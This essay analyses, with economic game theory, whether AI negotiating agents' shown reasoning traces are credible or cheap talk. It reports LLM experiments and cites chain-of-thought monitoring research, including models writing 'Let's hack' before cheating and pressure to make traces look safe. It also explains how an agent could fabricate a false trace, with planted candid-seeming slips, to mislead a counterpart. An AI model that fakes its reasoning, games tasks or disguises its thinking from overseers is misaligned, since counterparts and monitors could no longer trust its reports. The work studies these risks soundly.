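# Revealed reasoning traces in AI bargaining: cheap talk or credible signal

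## Bargaining with private information, and what a reasoning trace is

An AI agent that negotiates for a person or a company (its principal) can write out its thinking before it makes an offer. It lists the facts, tries a few prices and settles on one. This text is its reasoning trace, or chain of thought. The agent, or whoever runs it, can show the trace to the other side along with the offer, hoping to get a better deal. The bargainer that shows the trace is the sender, and the counterpart that reads it is the reader. The reader has to decide whether to believe the trace. Economists who study communication have worked for half a century on when it makes sense to believe people who would gain from lying.

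### The deals that private information blocks

A bargainer's reservation value is the worst deal it would accept rather than walk away. For a buyer, this is the highest price it would pay; for a seller, it is the lowest price it would accept. The reservation value depends on the bargainer's alternatives, so a seller with another customer offering 60 has no reason to take 59. If the buyer's reservation value is above the seller's, any price between the two leaves both better off than no deal. For example, if a good is worth 100 to the buyer and costs the seller 30, they can settle anywhere from 30 to 100 and have 70 to divide. Negotiation teachers call this range of prices the zone of possible agreement, and political scientists call it the bargaining range.

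Each side sees only its own end of the band. Harvard Law School's Program on Negotiation, on its *reservation point* page, advises people to work out their own limit and then estimate their counterpart's. But the counterpart can gain by misstating its limit. A seller with a cost of 30 does better if the buyer thinks the cost is 70. The buyer knows this, so it discounts what the seller tells it, even when the cost really is 70.

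Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, asked why states fight when fighting destroys value they could have shared. In his toy case two sides are splitting $100, and each can pay $20 for a fifty-fifty chance at the whole sum. Fighting is then worth $30 to each, so both do better with any split from $31/$69 to $69/$31. Fearon argues that ignorance of the other side's resolve does not explain why they miss such a split, because they could ask. But a state that gains by overstating its will to fight will overstate it, and in his model a costless announcement does not change the other side's demand. On 21 July 1914 Russia's foreign minister told the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate military measures against Serbia. He meant it, but the warning made little difference in Berlin, where Secretary of State Jagow had already predicted "some blustering in St. Petersburg".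 In 1904 Japan's leaders had good private evidence that their army could hold its own against Russia's, but the Russians would have had no reason to believe them if they had said so.

In ordinary trade the loss is smaller, but it is hard to eliminate. Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, studied a seller and a buyer of one object who each privately know their own value for it, where the two ranges of possible values are continuous and overlap. They proved that no bargaining procedure can guarantee a sale whenever the buyer values the object more, if either side may refuse to take part and no outsider provides a subsidy. Roughly, a procedure has to reward both sides for not misstating their values, and the rewards add up to more than the trade is worth. If both values are equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, the best possible procedure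 produces a sale only when the buyer's value is at least 1/4 above the seller's. A seller at 0.5 and a buyer at 0.7 would not trade. In total, 7 in every 16 pairs that could have gained from trading fail to do so, but these are the pairs with the least to gain, so the loss is about 16% of the possible gains. The theorem assumes, among other things, that money matters equally to a trader with or without the object. Garratt and Pycia (2014), in *Efficient Bilateral Trade*, dropped that assumption and found cases where fully efficient trade is possible.

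### What an agent writes before it makes an offer

A language model produces text piece by piece, with each piece depending on the text so far, so any intermediate steps it writes before its answer become part of the input for that answer. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two ways to get a model to write such steps. One is to prompt an ordinary model to think out loud. The resulting trace is output like any other, and training has pushed it to look helpful and harmless. The other is to train a reasoning model with reinforcement learning that rewards the final answer and mostly leaves the trace alone. Its traces may therefore contain things that training has taught the model to keep out of its answers. For example, some models have written "Let's hack" in their traces before cheating on a task.

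A model can also need the written steps to reach its answer. In the Transformer, the design behind nearly all frontier models, any long enough chain of dependent steps has to pass through the text, much as a person multiplying large numbers needs paper. On a hard enough task, then, some of the reasoning must be in the trace. Korbak and colleagues caution that other reasoning may never appear there, and that on easier tasks a model may write out its reasoning only because it tends to. Haggling over the price of a single good is probably an easier task, since the arithmetic can be as simple as finding the midpoint of 70 and 100.

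Their setting also differs from a bargain because they have developers reading the traces to catch misbehaviour. They decline to recommend that developers show traces to users, partly because visibility could create pressure to train the traces to "look safe". A seller whose profit depends on how a buyer reads its trace is under that kind of pressure from the start.

It also matters which text the buyer gets. Suppose a seller's agent has a cost of 70 and asks for 85.

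- The raw trace is everything the model wrote on the way to 85, false starts included. Somewhere in it may be a remark that the agent would take 71.
- A provider's summary is a shorter text that the company running the model derives from the raw trace. The remark about 71 may or may not survive.
- An explanation written afterwards is a new text for the buyer's benefit: our costs are 70, so 85 is fair.

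Only the raw trace came before the offer, so only it could have shaped the offer. A summary is at best as good a guide as the trace it summarizes. The explanation may be true, but it is meant to persuade the buyer, and the seller could have written it regardless of what came before. A buyer who receives text labeled "reasoning" may be unable to tell which of the three it is, and a provider may expose only the summary.

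### Talk, signals, indices and proof

Economists call a bargainer's private facts, such as whether its costs are low or high, its type. They have several names for the ways a bargainer can try to convince others of its type, and the argument about traces is largely about which name fits.

Cheap talk is a message that doesn't directly change the sender's payoff, binds nobody and can't be checked. An example is a job applicant telling an employer that she is highly able. Farrell and Rabin point out in *Cheap Talk* (1996) that the employer can still believe her if a job beyond her abilities would make her miserable.

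A costly signal is a message or act that is more burdensome for the types who would use it to mislead. The standard example is education, from *Job Market Signaling* (Spence, 1973). If weaker workers find a degree harder to earn, employers can pay graduates more without making the degree worth the effort for weaker workers.

An index is an observable feature tied so closely to the hidden fact that its owner cannot easily manipulate it. One of Spence's examples is a job applicant's age, which changes, but not by the applicant's choice.

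Verifiable disclosure is evidence that a sender can withhold but cannot falsify. For example, a company selling shares can choose not to show buyers its audited accounts, but it cannot change them (adapted from Milgrom, 2008, *What the Seller Won't Tell You*).

Costly signals work because their cost differs by type. In Spence's example, some workers are worth 1 to an employer and others 2, and *y* units of education cost the weaker group *y* and the stronger group *y*/2. Suppose employers pay 2 to anyone who reaches a threshold and 1 to everyone else. Any threshold between 1 and 2 then sorts the workers, because reaching it costs the weaker group more than the extra 1 in wages and the stronger group less. If education cost both groups the same, they would all make the same choice, and the employer would learn nothing from it, however much they had spent.

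A writer who calls a reasoning trace a "signal" may mean that it is nearly worthless or that it is good evidence, because the word has been used in different senses. The political scientist Robert Jervis distinguished signals from indices in a 1970 book on international relations. Snyder explains in *Robert Jervis* that Jervis's signals came "on the cheap", while an index was too costly to fake or too integral to the actor's make-up. Snyder adds that people now commonly call the pair cheap talk and costly signals. Spence took the two words from Jervis and used "signal" for any visible attribute that a person can alter, usually at some cost.

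The categories also differ by degree. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* (Kartik, 2008) treats cheap talk and verifiable disclosure as two ends of a scale. Lying takes no effort and carries no risk at one end, and is impossible at the other. Most real communication falls between them. Falsifying accounts, for example, takes time, and an auditor may discover it. Producing a false trace presumably takes some effort too, but without testing it is not obvious how much, or whether a liar needs more effort than an honest sender.

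### One buyer, one seller, two possible costs

A buyer values a good at 100, and everybody knows it. The seller's cost, which is also its reservation value, is either 30 or 70 with equal probability, and only the seller knows which. AI agents bargain for both. By custom, the parties settle halfway between 100 and what the buyer believes the cost to be, so the only possible offers are 65, if the buyer believes the cost is 30, and 85, if it believes the cost is 70.

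| Seller's cost | Buyer's offer | Seller's gain | Buyer's gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 65 | 35 | 35 |
| 30 | 85 | 55 | 15 |
| 70 | 65 | 0 (walks away) | 0 |
| 70 | 85 | 15 | 15 |

A buyer that has learned nothing about the cost has to pick one of the two offers. If it offers 65, it gains 35 half the time and nothing the other half, for an average of 17.5. If it offers 85, both kinds of seller accept and it gains 15 for certain. So it offers 65. The high-cost seller rejects this offer, even though the good is worth 30 more to the buyer than to the seller. Since this happens half the time, the expected loss is 15.

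The example needs the custom because a buyer free to name any price would offer a high-cost seller exactly 70, and that seller would then gain nothing by convincing the buyer that its cost is high. Efficient trade is also easier to achieve here than in Myerson and Satterthwaite's setting. Their theorem requires continuous ranges of values on both sides, and they give a case with two possible values for each trader where a fixed price achieves every worthwhile sale. A fixed price of 85 would do the same here, since the seller would accept it whatever its cost. But the buyer would not choose that price, because it would gain only 15, compared with the 17.5 it can expect otherwise.

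If the seller's agent shows a reasoning trace based on a cost of 70 and the buyer believes it, the buyer offers 85. The high-cost seller and the buyer each gain 15, where both would otherwise have gained nothing. As long as low-cost sellers also show honest traces and accept 65, the buyer's average gain rises from 17.5 to 25, and the two sides recover the missing 15 in average joint gains.

But a low-cost seller can gain by posing as a high-cost one. An honest trace gets it a price of 65 and a gain of 35, while a trace built around a cost of 70 would get it a price of 85 and a gain of 55. The extra 20 comes entirely from the buyer, and it exceeds the 15 that an honest high-cost seller stands to lose if the buyer doesn't believe its trace. If low-cost sellers always do this and the buyer keeps believing them, the buyer pays every seller 85 and gains 15, which is less than it would gain if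 it had never read a trace.

Either agent can write that its cost is 70. What, if anything, about a reasoning trace would make that claim harder to write for the seller whose cost is 30?

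## The view that a trace nobody can check is cheap talk

On the cheap-talk view, nothing stops an agent from writing a false reasoning trace. An agent selling a good that costs 30 can write out the reasoning of an agent whose good costs 70, and writing the false trace takes the same few seconds of computing as writing an honest one. If the buyer cannot check the text, the trace is a long version of the sentence "my cost is 70", and the buyer should give it no more weight than that sentence.

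### Why copying defeats the honest trace

A short argument shows that, in the running example, no trace works as a signal as long as every trace is free to every seller, even if buyers try to learn the style of honest ones.

An offer of 85 brings the buyer a sure 15, while an offer of 65 brings it either 35 or nothing, depending on the seller's cost. The buyer will therefore offer 85 only if it puts the chance of a high cost at 4 in 7 or more, about 57%. Before reading a trace, it puts that chance at 50%. Traces can't raise the figure every time, because the beliefs of a reader who interprets evidence correctly must average out to its prior belief. If some traces raise it to 57%, others must lower it below 50%. But those lead to an offer of 65, and any seller would do better with a trace that might get 85. So no seller shows the weaker traces, which means that the stronger ones can't be informative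 and the buyer offers 65 whatever it reads.

When sellers of both types send the same message, or the same mix of messages, economists call it pooling. In a separating outcome, each type would send a different message. Once the buyer ignores messages, sellers have no reason to make them informative, so the buyer has no reason to start paying attention. This is a babbling equilibrium. The seller whose cost really is 70 can't convince the buyer of it, even with a true trace.

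Farrell and Rabin identify such cases by testing whether a claim is self-signaling, meaning that the speaker wants the listener to believe it if and only if it is true. A seller's claim that "my cost is 70" fails this test because the seller wants the buyer to believe it whether or not it is true. In their own example, a job applicant's claim to have high ability also fails if she wants the better-paid job regardless of her ability.

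They also point out that babbling is an equilibrium in every cheap-talk game, even when nobody has a reason to lie, but they think it absurd to expect babbling in that case. People start from the usual meaning of the words and then ask, "Why would she want me to think that?" So a buyer that holds the cheap-talk view need not disregard every trace. For each claim, it can consider which types of seller would want the claim to be believed.

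*Cheap Talk in Bilateral Trade* (Tucker-Foltz and Zeckhauser, 2026) proves a similar result for a much wider class of cases. In its model, the buyer privately knows its value and the seller its cost. They exchange free messages for a fixed number of rounds, and then the seller posts a price, which the buyer takes or leaves. If there is only one good, any equilibrium of this game can be replaced by one in which the messages carry no information and each type's expected payoff is unchanged. The seller names the price here, whereas the buyer does in the running example, but the obstacle is the same.

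They illustrate it with a code that would benefit both sides on average if buyers kept to it, but that some buyers have reason to break. A buyer values a good at $100 with probability 5%, at $50 with probability 30% and at $10 with probability 65%. The seller's cost is zero with probability 60% and $40 otherwise. Without talk, the seller posts $50 whatever its cost, so a buyer who values the good at $10 never gets it, even when it costs nothing to supply. Now suppose the buyer proposes to say "A" if its value is $100 or $10, and "B" if its value is $50. On hearing "A", a seller with no costs would charge $10 and a seller with a cost of $40 would charge $100. If buyers kept to the code, the seller's expected profit would rise from $11.90 to $15.60, the buyer's expected surplus would rise from $2.50 to $2.70, and every worthwhile sale would go through. But a buyer with a value of $50 gains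 nothing by saying "B", and can expect to gain $24 by saying "A". If it says "A" and the seller believes it, the seller's expected profit drops to $7.20, so a seller who anticipates this ignores the code.

### Whether length and detail help

A trace looks more like evidence than a bare claim does. It might include a breakdown of a claimed cost of 70 into 41 for parts, 19 for labor and 10 for freight, a possible asking price of 80, and a corrected arithmetic error. People tend to find such detail convincing, partly because it takes a person effort to invent a detailed story and keep it consistent. A language model may not need that effort, but this is a factual claim that people who think traces are hard to fake would dispute.

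If detail takes no effort to produce, though, it adds nothing. The argument about the running example doesn't depend on how long the traces are or how many different ones are possible. Tucker-Foltz and Zeckhauser's theorem likewise holds for any finite number of possible messages and any number of rounds. The list of all texts of up to 10,000 words is very long but finite, and a low-cost seller can pick the same trace from it.

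This also applies to remarks that seem to hurt the seller. A seller with a cost of 30 loses little by writing "I would take 71 if pressed" in its trace, since a price of 71 would still leave it a profit of 41. The line looks like a slip, which makes the rest of the trace seem candid. If buyers came to trust traces with such slips, low-cost sellers would add them.

Detail helps if it gives the buyer something to check. If a trace names the freight company, for example, the buyer can call the company. The trace is then no longer cheap talk, though the buyer is persuaded by the call rather than by the trace itself.

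### What a mildly biased sender can convey

Haggling over a price is an extreme case, because the seller always wants the buyer to think its cost is higher. In *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982), Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel worked out what happens when the sender wants to mislead the reader only a little. For example, a roofer advising a homeowner on how much of a roof to replace would like somewhat more work than the roof needs, but not a job so large that the customer complains.

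In the standard version of their model, the sender sees a number *t*, equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and sends a free message. The reader then chooses an action *a* and loses (*a* − *t*)², so it wants *a* to equal *t*. The sender loses (*a* − *t* − *b*)², so it wants *a* to equal *t* + *b*. Both sides know *b*, the sender's bias.

The sender can't credibly report an exact number in this game. If the reader took the number at face value, the sender would add *b* to it. If the reader subtracted *b* to compensate, the sender would add 2*b*, and so on. Farrell and Rabin explain that this rules out only precise talk, so talk can still have value. If the reader recognizes just a few coarse claims, such as "low", "middle" and "high", moving up to the next claim may exaggerate by more than the sender wants.

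Hasani Balyani, Amiri-Margavi and colleagues (2026), in *Truthful AI Advisors*, set out the steps before trying the game on language models:

- A reader who learns only that *t* lies in a certain interval does best to choose the midpoint.
- A sender whose *t* is exactly on the border between two intervals must find both claims equally good, or senders near the border would switch. So its favorite action, *t* + *b*, has to be halfway between the two midpoints.
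- It follows that each interval is longer than the one below it by 4*b*.
- The lengths of *N* intervals have to add up to 1, so the lowest interval has length (1 − 2*N*(*N* − 1)*b*)/*N*. This has to be more than zero, so *N* intervals are possible only if 2*N*(*N* − 1)*b* is below 1.

When *b* = 1/20, the sender can convey at most three different things: that *t* is below about 0.133, between 0.133 and 0.467, or above 0.467. Four intervals are not possible because 2*N*(*N* − 1)*b* must be below 1, and it is 0.6 with three intervals but 1.2 with four. The reader responds to the three claims with actions of about 0.067, 0.3 and 0.733. A sender at the lower border, 0.133, would like an action of 0.183, which is equally far from 0.067 and 0.3, so it has no reason to prefer either of the first two claims.

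In this game, a sender could still write a long trace that arrives at *t* = 0.3127, but the reader would learn only that *t* is in the middle interval, which it could have learned from one word.

The vagueness hurts both sides. With three intervals, the reader's average loss is about 0.016, compared with 0.083 if it learns nothing and zero if it learns *t* exactly. The sender's average loss is always *b*² more than the reader's, so on average across all values of *t*, the sender would also do better if it could commit to telling the truth. It can't, because once it has seen a particular *t*, it would rather exaggerate.

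As the bias grows, the claims get coarser. Even two intervals are possible only when *b* is below 1/4, and from there up the sender conveys nothing. The price example is well beyond that point because, on a scale where a cost of 30 is 0 and a cost of 70 is 1, the low-cost seller wants the buyer's belief to be wrong by the full length. The comparison is loose, since the running example has only two possible costs, but it explains why talk that works fairly well between a roofer and a homeowner can fail completely over a price.

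### Talk that affects whether there is a deal

So far the low-cost seller has had only the price to think about, but often it also has to worry about whether there will be a deal. Farrell and Gibbons (1989), in *Cheap talk can matter in bargaining*, used this concern to show that free, uncheckable talk can be informative even in bargaining over a single good. In their model, the two sides talk before serious bargaining begins, and someone who claims to be keen gets a worse price but a better chance of a deal. People with more to gain from trading care more about the chance of a deal relative to the price, so they are more willing to claim to be keen.

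To show the mechanism, suppose we change the running example so that the buyer has to spend time on the deal before it can make an offer. This time costs nothing for half of all buyers and 20 for the other half, and only the buyer knows which kind it is. The seller's agent shows its trace first, and the buyer then decides whether to go on.

If the trace reveals a cost of 30, the price will be 65 and the buyer will gain 35, so both kinds of buyer continue. If it reveals a cost of 70, the price will be 85 and the buyer will gain only 15, so the busy buyers drop out. A low-cost seller therefore tells the truth, because that gets it 35 for certain, while posing as a high-cost seller gets it 55 only half the time, for an average of 27.5. The high-cost seller also tells the truth, because a price of 65 is below its cost. The table gives average gains, after subtracting the cost of the buyer's time.

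| | Uninformative traces | Honest traces |
|---|---|---|
| Seller with a cost of 30 | 17.5 | 35 |
| Seller with a cost of 70 | 0 | 7.5 |
| Buyer with time to spare | 17.5 | 25 |
| Busy buyer | 0 (drops out) | 7.5 |

The trace is still free to send, and the buyer still can't check it. The low-cost seller stays honest because some buyers drop out after reading a high-cost trace. If more than 7 in 11 buyers (about 64%) would go on after reading one, the low-cost seller would do better to lie. With AI agents, more buyers may go on, because bargaining takes less of their time. If no buyer minded the time, none would drop out, and the low-cost seller would go back to copying the high-cost trace. Buyers might still have other reasons to leave, such as a rival seller.

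In *On the Empirical Content of Cheap-Talk Signaling*, Backus, Blake and Tadelis (2019) found evidence of this trade-off in millions of real online bargaining interactions. Items listed at multiples of $100 received offers 8% to 12% lower than other items, but were 15% to 25% more likely to sell. Even experienced sellers use round prices, although listing at $200 looks like a mistake when, as Chicago Policy Review's *Cheap Talk and the Economics of Negotiation* points out, a seller could ask for $198 instead. Backus and colleagues argue that some sellers do this to show they will cut the price to sell faster.

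As a rough example, suppose that a round price lowers offers by 10% but makes a sale 20% more likely, and that the seller gets whatever the buyer offers. The seller then gains from a round price if their reservation value is below 40% of the usual offer, and loses money if it is above that. So only a seller who badly wants to get rid of something gains by looking eager.

This doesn't contradict Tucker-Foltz and Zeckhauser's theorem. In their model, taking part costs nothing, and the buyer always stays to see the price.

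### What the sender wants, as opposed to what it would accept

Much of a trace may have nothing to do with the worst acceptable price. For example, an agent negotiating a contract might write that its principal cares more about the delivery date than the warranty. Such claims about aims are often easier to believe than claims about reservation values, because the reader may have no reason to want the opposite.

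Suppose two issues remain and each side will get its way on one. The sender values them at 8 and 2, or at 2 and 8, and only the sender knows which. The reader values each at 5, so it loses nothing by letting the sender have its stated favorite. The sender gets 8 if it names its true favorite and 2 if it lies, so the claim is self-signaling and the reader can believe it without checking. Without the message, the reader would have to guess, and the sender would get 5 on average. The message therefore raises the average joint gain from 10 to 13.

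Whether the sender is honest depends on how the reader uses its answer. Suppose the reader charges 5 for whichever issue the sender names and gives up the other for free. If the sender names its true favorite, it can pay for it and end up with 3, or take the other issue and end up with 2. If it names the other issue instead, it gets its favorite for free and ends up with 8. So it lies, and the reader learns to ignore its answer. People who haggle at markets do something similar when they admire one rug and ask casually about the one they want.

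Tucker-Foltz and Zeckhauser found that cheap talk can change the outcome in several kinds of trade, including trade in several goods, repeated trade in one good, and trade where the seller knows something that affects the buyer's value. An example of the last kind, with illustrative prices, is a dealer with a single car, which cost $30 and is either red or blue. Half the buyers are sticklers, who would pay $40 for a car in their favorite color and nothing for the other color. The rest are enthusiasts, who would pay $48 for their favorite color and $46 for the other. If buyers say nothing, the dealer reveals the color and charges $46, and only enthusiasts buy. If buyers first name a favorite color and it matches the car, the dealer does better to charge $40 and sell to the sticklers too. The dealer's expected profit rises from $8 to $9, and the buyer's expected surplus from $0.50 to $2. An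 enthusiast gains nothing on average by lying. If red and blue cars are equally common, an enthusiast who tells the truth gains $8 when the car is their favorite color and nothing when it isn't, while one who lies gains $2 or $6, so both average $4.

A credible answer can also hurt the person who gives it. In another of their examples, a seller of two goods asks the buyer which one it values more. The buyer does best to answer truthfully, but the seller then uses the answer to choose what to offer. If the buyer names the first good, the seller no longer sells the second one by itself, so the buyer loses a cheap alternative and may have to pay more for the pair. The seller's expected profit rises from $335 to $339, and the buyer's expected surplus falls from $15 to $11.

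Tucker-Foltz and Zeckhauser think the buyer could not refuse to answer, because the seller can announce that it will take silence to mean the first good. Farrell and Rabin are suspicious of equilibria in which one side has to misread "no comment". In their example, a job applicant knows which of two tasks needs doing, and an employer who learns this from her will hire her for less. She would refuse to tell whichever task it was, so her refusal reveals nothing, and they doubt that the employer could treat it as an answer. The case of the two goods seems different because only one of the three types of buyer would gain from silence. A seller who realized this would know a silent buyer's type.

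A buyer can therefore have reason to believe one part of a trace but not another. If an agent's trace includes both "delivery matters most to us" and "we can't go below 70", the buyer might believe the first statement, provided the buyer doesn't plan to charge for early delivery, and ignore the second. The agent has to consider how the buyer will use what it reads.

### Announcing what one will do

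Traces also contain plans, such as "if they offer less than 80, I will walk away". Farrell and Rabin add another test for plans. A plan is self-committing if the speaker has a reason to carry it out once the listener believes it. Threats to walk away often fail both tests. A seller with a cost of 30 wants the buyer to believe it will refuse 65, but if the buyer offers 65 anyway, the seller gains 35 by accepting.

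The game theorist Robert Aumann raised a harder case in 1990, and Farrell and Rabin discuss it. Two hunters, Artemis and Calliope, each have to decide whether to hunt stag or rabbits. Catching a stag takes both of them. Artemis's payoff comes first in each cell:

| | Calliope hunts stag | Calliope hunts rabbits |
|---|---|---|
| Artemis hunts stag | 9, 9 | 0, 8 |
| Artemis hunts rabbits | 8, 0 | 7, 7 |

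Artemis tells Calliope that she will hunt stag. The announcement is self-committing because, if Calliope believes it, she will hunt stag, and then Artemis does best to hunt stag too. It is also good advice, since both would rather have 9 than 7. But Aumann objects that Artemis would want Calliope to believe it even if she planned to hunt rabbits, because she gets 8 from hunting rabbits when Calliope goes after the stag and only 7 when Calliope competes for the rabbits. Artemis would make the announcement whatever her plans, so Calliope learns nothing from it. Hunting stag is the better choice for Calliope only if she thinks the chance that Artemis will join her is above 7 in 8.

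Farrell and Rabin find this argument forceful but suspect that talk would still help the hunters coordinate a good deal. They give the example of a firm proposing to a competitor that both cut their output. Each firm would want the other to agree even if it planned to cheat itself, so by Aumann's reasoning the proposal is harmless. Antitrust law nevertheless discourages competitors from talking about prices, and Farrell and Rabin think that experiments and common sense mostly support the law. Their reply is more a guess about how people behave than a refutation of Aumann, and language models might behave differently.

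### How language models behave when talk is cheap

Lorè and Heydari (2026), in *Communication Enhances LLMs' Stability in Strategic Thinking*, had pairs of small language models play ten rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting but both do better if both cooperate. In some runs, each model could send a one-sentence message before each round. Both models were told that the messages were not binding and should be treated with caution. They tested four models in six settings, such as business and international relations, and measured how smoothly the average rate of cooperation changed from round to round. Messages made these changes significantly smoother in 17 of the 24 combinations of model and setting.

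Lorè, Zhu and Heydari (2026) ran a larger study, *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents*, with three more games, including a stag hunt, and 19,200 pairs of models. This time they counted how often each model switched its action from one round to the next. On average, messages cut the switching rate from 63.8% to 18.9%. Of the 96 combinations of model, game and setting, 71 became significantly steadier and five became less steady. Play also became more cooperative, and average payoffs rose in every game.

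Several details count against reading this as support for Farrell and Rabin. Two of the models, Qwen and Granite, switched more than 90% of the time without messages, mostly by alternating between the two actions. They did this even in a game where cooperating is the better choice whatever the other player does. Most of the average reduction in switching came from these two. In the other two models, Gemma and Falcon, messages reduced switching by only 14.5 and 8.3 percentage points. Messages also reduced switching more in the Prisoner's Dilemma (45.8 points) than in the stag hunt (38.7 points), even though a promise to cooperate in a Prisoner's Dilemma is neither self-signaling nor self-committing.

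Lorè and colleagues then replayed recorded games and replaced the partner's latest message with unrelated filler text. In Qwen, the real message reduced the expected switching rate by 12.9 points and the filler reduced it by 7.4. In Falcon, the filler reduced it slightly more than the real message did, by 4.8 points against 4.4. So part of the effect comes from having some text in the prompt, whatever its content. The switching rate also doesn't measure whether the models did what they had promised in their messages, and a model can switch less often after receiving a message without having learned anything about its partner's plans.

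Hasani Balyani and colleagues tested something closer to a bargainer's claim about its private facts. They had four language models (GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and Llama 3.3 70B) play the sender in Crawford and Sobel's game. Each model saw the number *t*, its bias and the payoff rule, and wrote one short message with no explanation. The test covered five levels of bias from 0 to 0.12, three versions of the instructions and 200 values of *t*, for a total of 12,000 messages.

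The models revealed far more about *t* than the theory allows. The researchers scored the messages from 0, if they revealed nothing about *t*, to 1, if they revealed it fully. At a bias of 0.01, the models scored 0.94, compared with 0.53 for the most informative equilibrium. At a bias of 0.12, they scored 0.78, compared with 0.18. The models mostly reported a number close to *t* + *b* rather than a vague claim such as "low" or "high", so a reader who knew the bias could subtract it and recover *t* almost exactly. The scores differed little between instructions that stressed honesty and instructions that told the model to maximize its own payoff.

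People also tend to reveal more than theory predicts. Farrell and Rabin mention a bargaining experiment in which people who could talk captured more of the gains from trade than Myerson and Satterthwaite's limit allows. *How Communication Improves Efficiency in Bargaining Games* describes a similar result, which was strongest when people talked face to face. Farrell and Rabin infer that some people tell the truth even when they would benefit from lying.

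That explanation fits the language models less well. Hasani Balyani and colleagues describe their result as evidence of excess truthfulness, but a message of *t* + *b* is the best possible lie to tell a reader who takes numbers at face value, because such a reader chooses exactly the action the sender wants. The models never faced a reader who discounted their messages. The researchers fitted a statistical rule to the messages afterward to work out what a reader could have inferred. A model that had seen a reader subtract 0.12 might have started adding 0.24. Llama may not have been strategic, since it passed only 1 of 15 checks on whether it understood the game, while Claude passed all 15 and GPT-4o passed 13.

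The largest bias in the test was also only 0.12, less than half the level at which Crawford and Sobel's sender stops conveying any information. A seller that wants the highest possible price has a much stronger reason to mislead than any of the tested models had.

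## The view that a trace is informative because it is hard to fake

The argument that traces are cheap talk assumes that a seller whose good costs 30 can write a convincing trace for a cost of 70 as easily as a seller whose good really costs 70. People who think traces are informative reject that assumption. They may think that a false trace takes more effort than an honest one, or that many agents can't produce one at all. Either could make traces informative, but only if the trace is much harder to write for the seller whose good costs 30.

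### How much harder faking has to be

Suppose the buyer offers 85 to any seller who shows a high-cost trace and 65 to everyone else. A low-cost seller gains 35 if it is honest, and 55 minus the cost of faking if it fakes a high-cost trace. It therefore stays honest if faking costs at least 20. A high-cost seller gains 15 minus the cost of producing its trace, or nothing if it shows no trace, so it takes part only if the trace costs at most 15. If both conditions hold, the types separate and the buyer can believe the trace.

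If a high-cost trace costs both types of seller the same to produce, any cost high enough to stop the low-cost seller from faking one will also stop the honest high-cost seller from showing one. If the trace costs 10, both types will show it. If it costs 17, the high-cost seller won't show it, but the low-cost seller still comes out 3 ahead by faking.

This is worse than the equivalent case in Spence's job market, where all workers get the same raise for reaching the threshold, so equal costs lead them all to make the same choice. In the bargain, the liar gains 20 from being believed and the honest seller gains only 15, so an equal cost deters honest sellers first.

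Providers charge for computing by the token (a word or piece of a word), so a false trace costs as much as a true one of the same length. A seller that pays for a trace of 100,000 tokens shows that it can afford them, but not whether its good costs 30 or 70.

Length would be a signal if each page were harder for a liar to write than for an honest seller. Suppose a page costs an honest seller 1 and a liar 2, because the liar has to keep its story consistent with what the buyer already knows. If buyers trust only traces above a certain length, any requirement from 10 to 15 pages separates the types. The buyer learns the same thing from 10 pages as from 15, but the honest seller keeps 5 of its gain at 10 and nothing at 15. Nothing guarantees that buyers will settle on 10. Spence found this kind of waste in his example too, where raising the threshold hurts the stronger workers without giving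 employers any new information.

Spence also points out that something can be a signal for one kind of job but not for another, because its cost may correlate with one ability and not with others. A long trace without mistakes may be good evidence that a capable model wrote it, since such a trace is harder for weaker models to produce. But either seller can use a capable model, and the model's ability is unrelated to what the good costs.

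In some games, a cost that is equal for everyone can still separate types. Kartik cites work by Austen-Smith and Banks that lets senders in Crawford and Sobel's game "burn money" as well as talk. If senders can burn enough, the types can separate fully, because those with a higher *t* gain more from a higher action. De Haan, Offerman and Sloof (2011) tested a game with both options on people. The senders preferred free messages, and high types began to burn money only when the two sides' interests moved further apart and talk started to break down. Burning money can't help in the price example, because the liar has more to gain than the honest sender.

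### Exaggeration that the reader can discount

Messages can also be informative when lying lowers the sender's payoff, even if this doesn't stop anyone from lying. Kartik adds such a loss to Crawford and Sobel's game. It can come from the effort and risk of falsifying something or from a dislike of lying. In his main example, a sender whose true number is *t* and who claims *m* loses *k*(*m* − *t*)², where the constant *k* sets how heavily lies are penalized. Doubling the size of a lie therefore quadruples the loss.

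When senders can exaggerate without penalty, exaggeration escalates until precise claims are no longer credible. The escalation stops if each further step of exaggeration is harder for the sender than the last. Nearly every sender still exaggerates, but the reader knows by how much and can work back to the truth.

Take a bias *b* of 1/2, at which free talk conveys nothing, and set *k* to 1. Kartik's formulas then give the following results:

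- A sender with *t* = 0.2 claims to be at about 0.53, and the reader correctly infers 0.2.
- If that sender told the truth, the reader would expect the usual exaggeration and infer about 0.04. The sender has to exaggerate just to be understood.
- Claims can't go above 1, so senders with a high *t* run out of room. Everyone above about 0.39 claims to be at 1, and the reader, unable to tell them apart, chooses about 0.70.

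The reader's average loss falls to about 0.019, from 0.083 when it learns nothing. In this example the messages are informative only if *k* is greater than *b* − 1/4, so the stronger the sender's motive to mislead, the larger the penalty for lying must be.

De Haan and colleagues found that Kartik's model fitted their experimental data best, which suggests that people behave as though lying makes them worse off. It is less clear whether anything similar applies to a language model. Training may make it less likely to write falsehoods, but the company using it chooses its instructions and can switch to another model.

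Even if the lying cost exists, Kartik's result helps least with the seller whose cost is 70, the case that matters most in the running example. Senders at the bottom of the scale can set themselves apart by exaggerating moderately, but this seller is at the top and has no higher claim to make.

### Signs that the sender only partly controls

An index can be hard to fake even if it takes few resources to produce. But Jervis thought actors could still manipulate indices, and as Snyder notes, he also studied how they do it.

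Blushing is a sign that people only partly control. Frank (1987), in *If Homo Economicus Could Choose His Own Utility Function*, observes that a blush can give away a lie, yet being known as a blusher is a great advantage where people need to trust each other. He modeled which tastes would emerge if tastes could help solve such problems, where people do better if they can bind themselves to do something they will later not want to do.

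An agent that can't keep its principal's true cost out of its trace would be like a person who blushes when lying. Suppose a company sells many goods, half with a cost of 30 and half with a cost of 70. If buyers know that its agent can't hide the cost, they believe its traces, and the company gains 35 on each low-cost good and 15 on each high-cost good, for an average of 25. With an agent that nobody believes, it gains 35 on each low-cost good and nothing on the others, for an average of 17.5. The company would prefer the agent to lie about each low-cost good, but it earns more overall because the agent can't.

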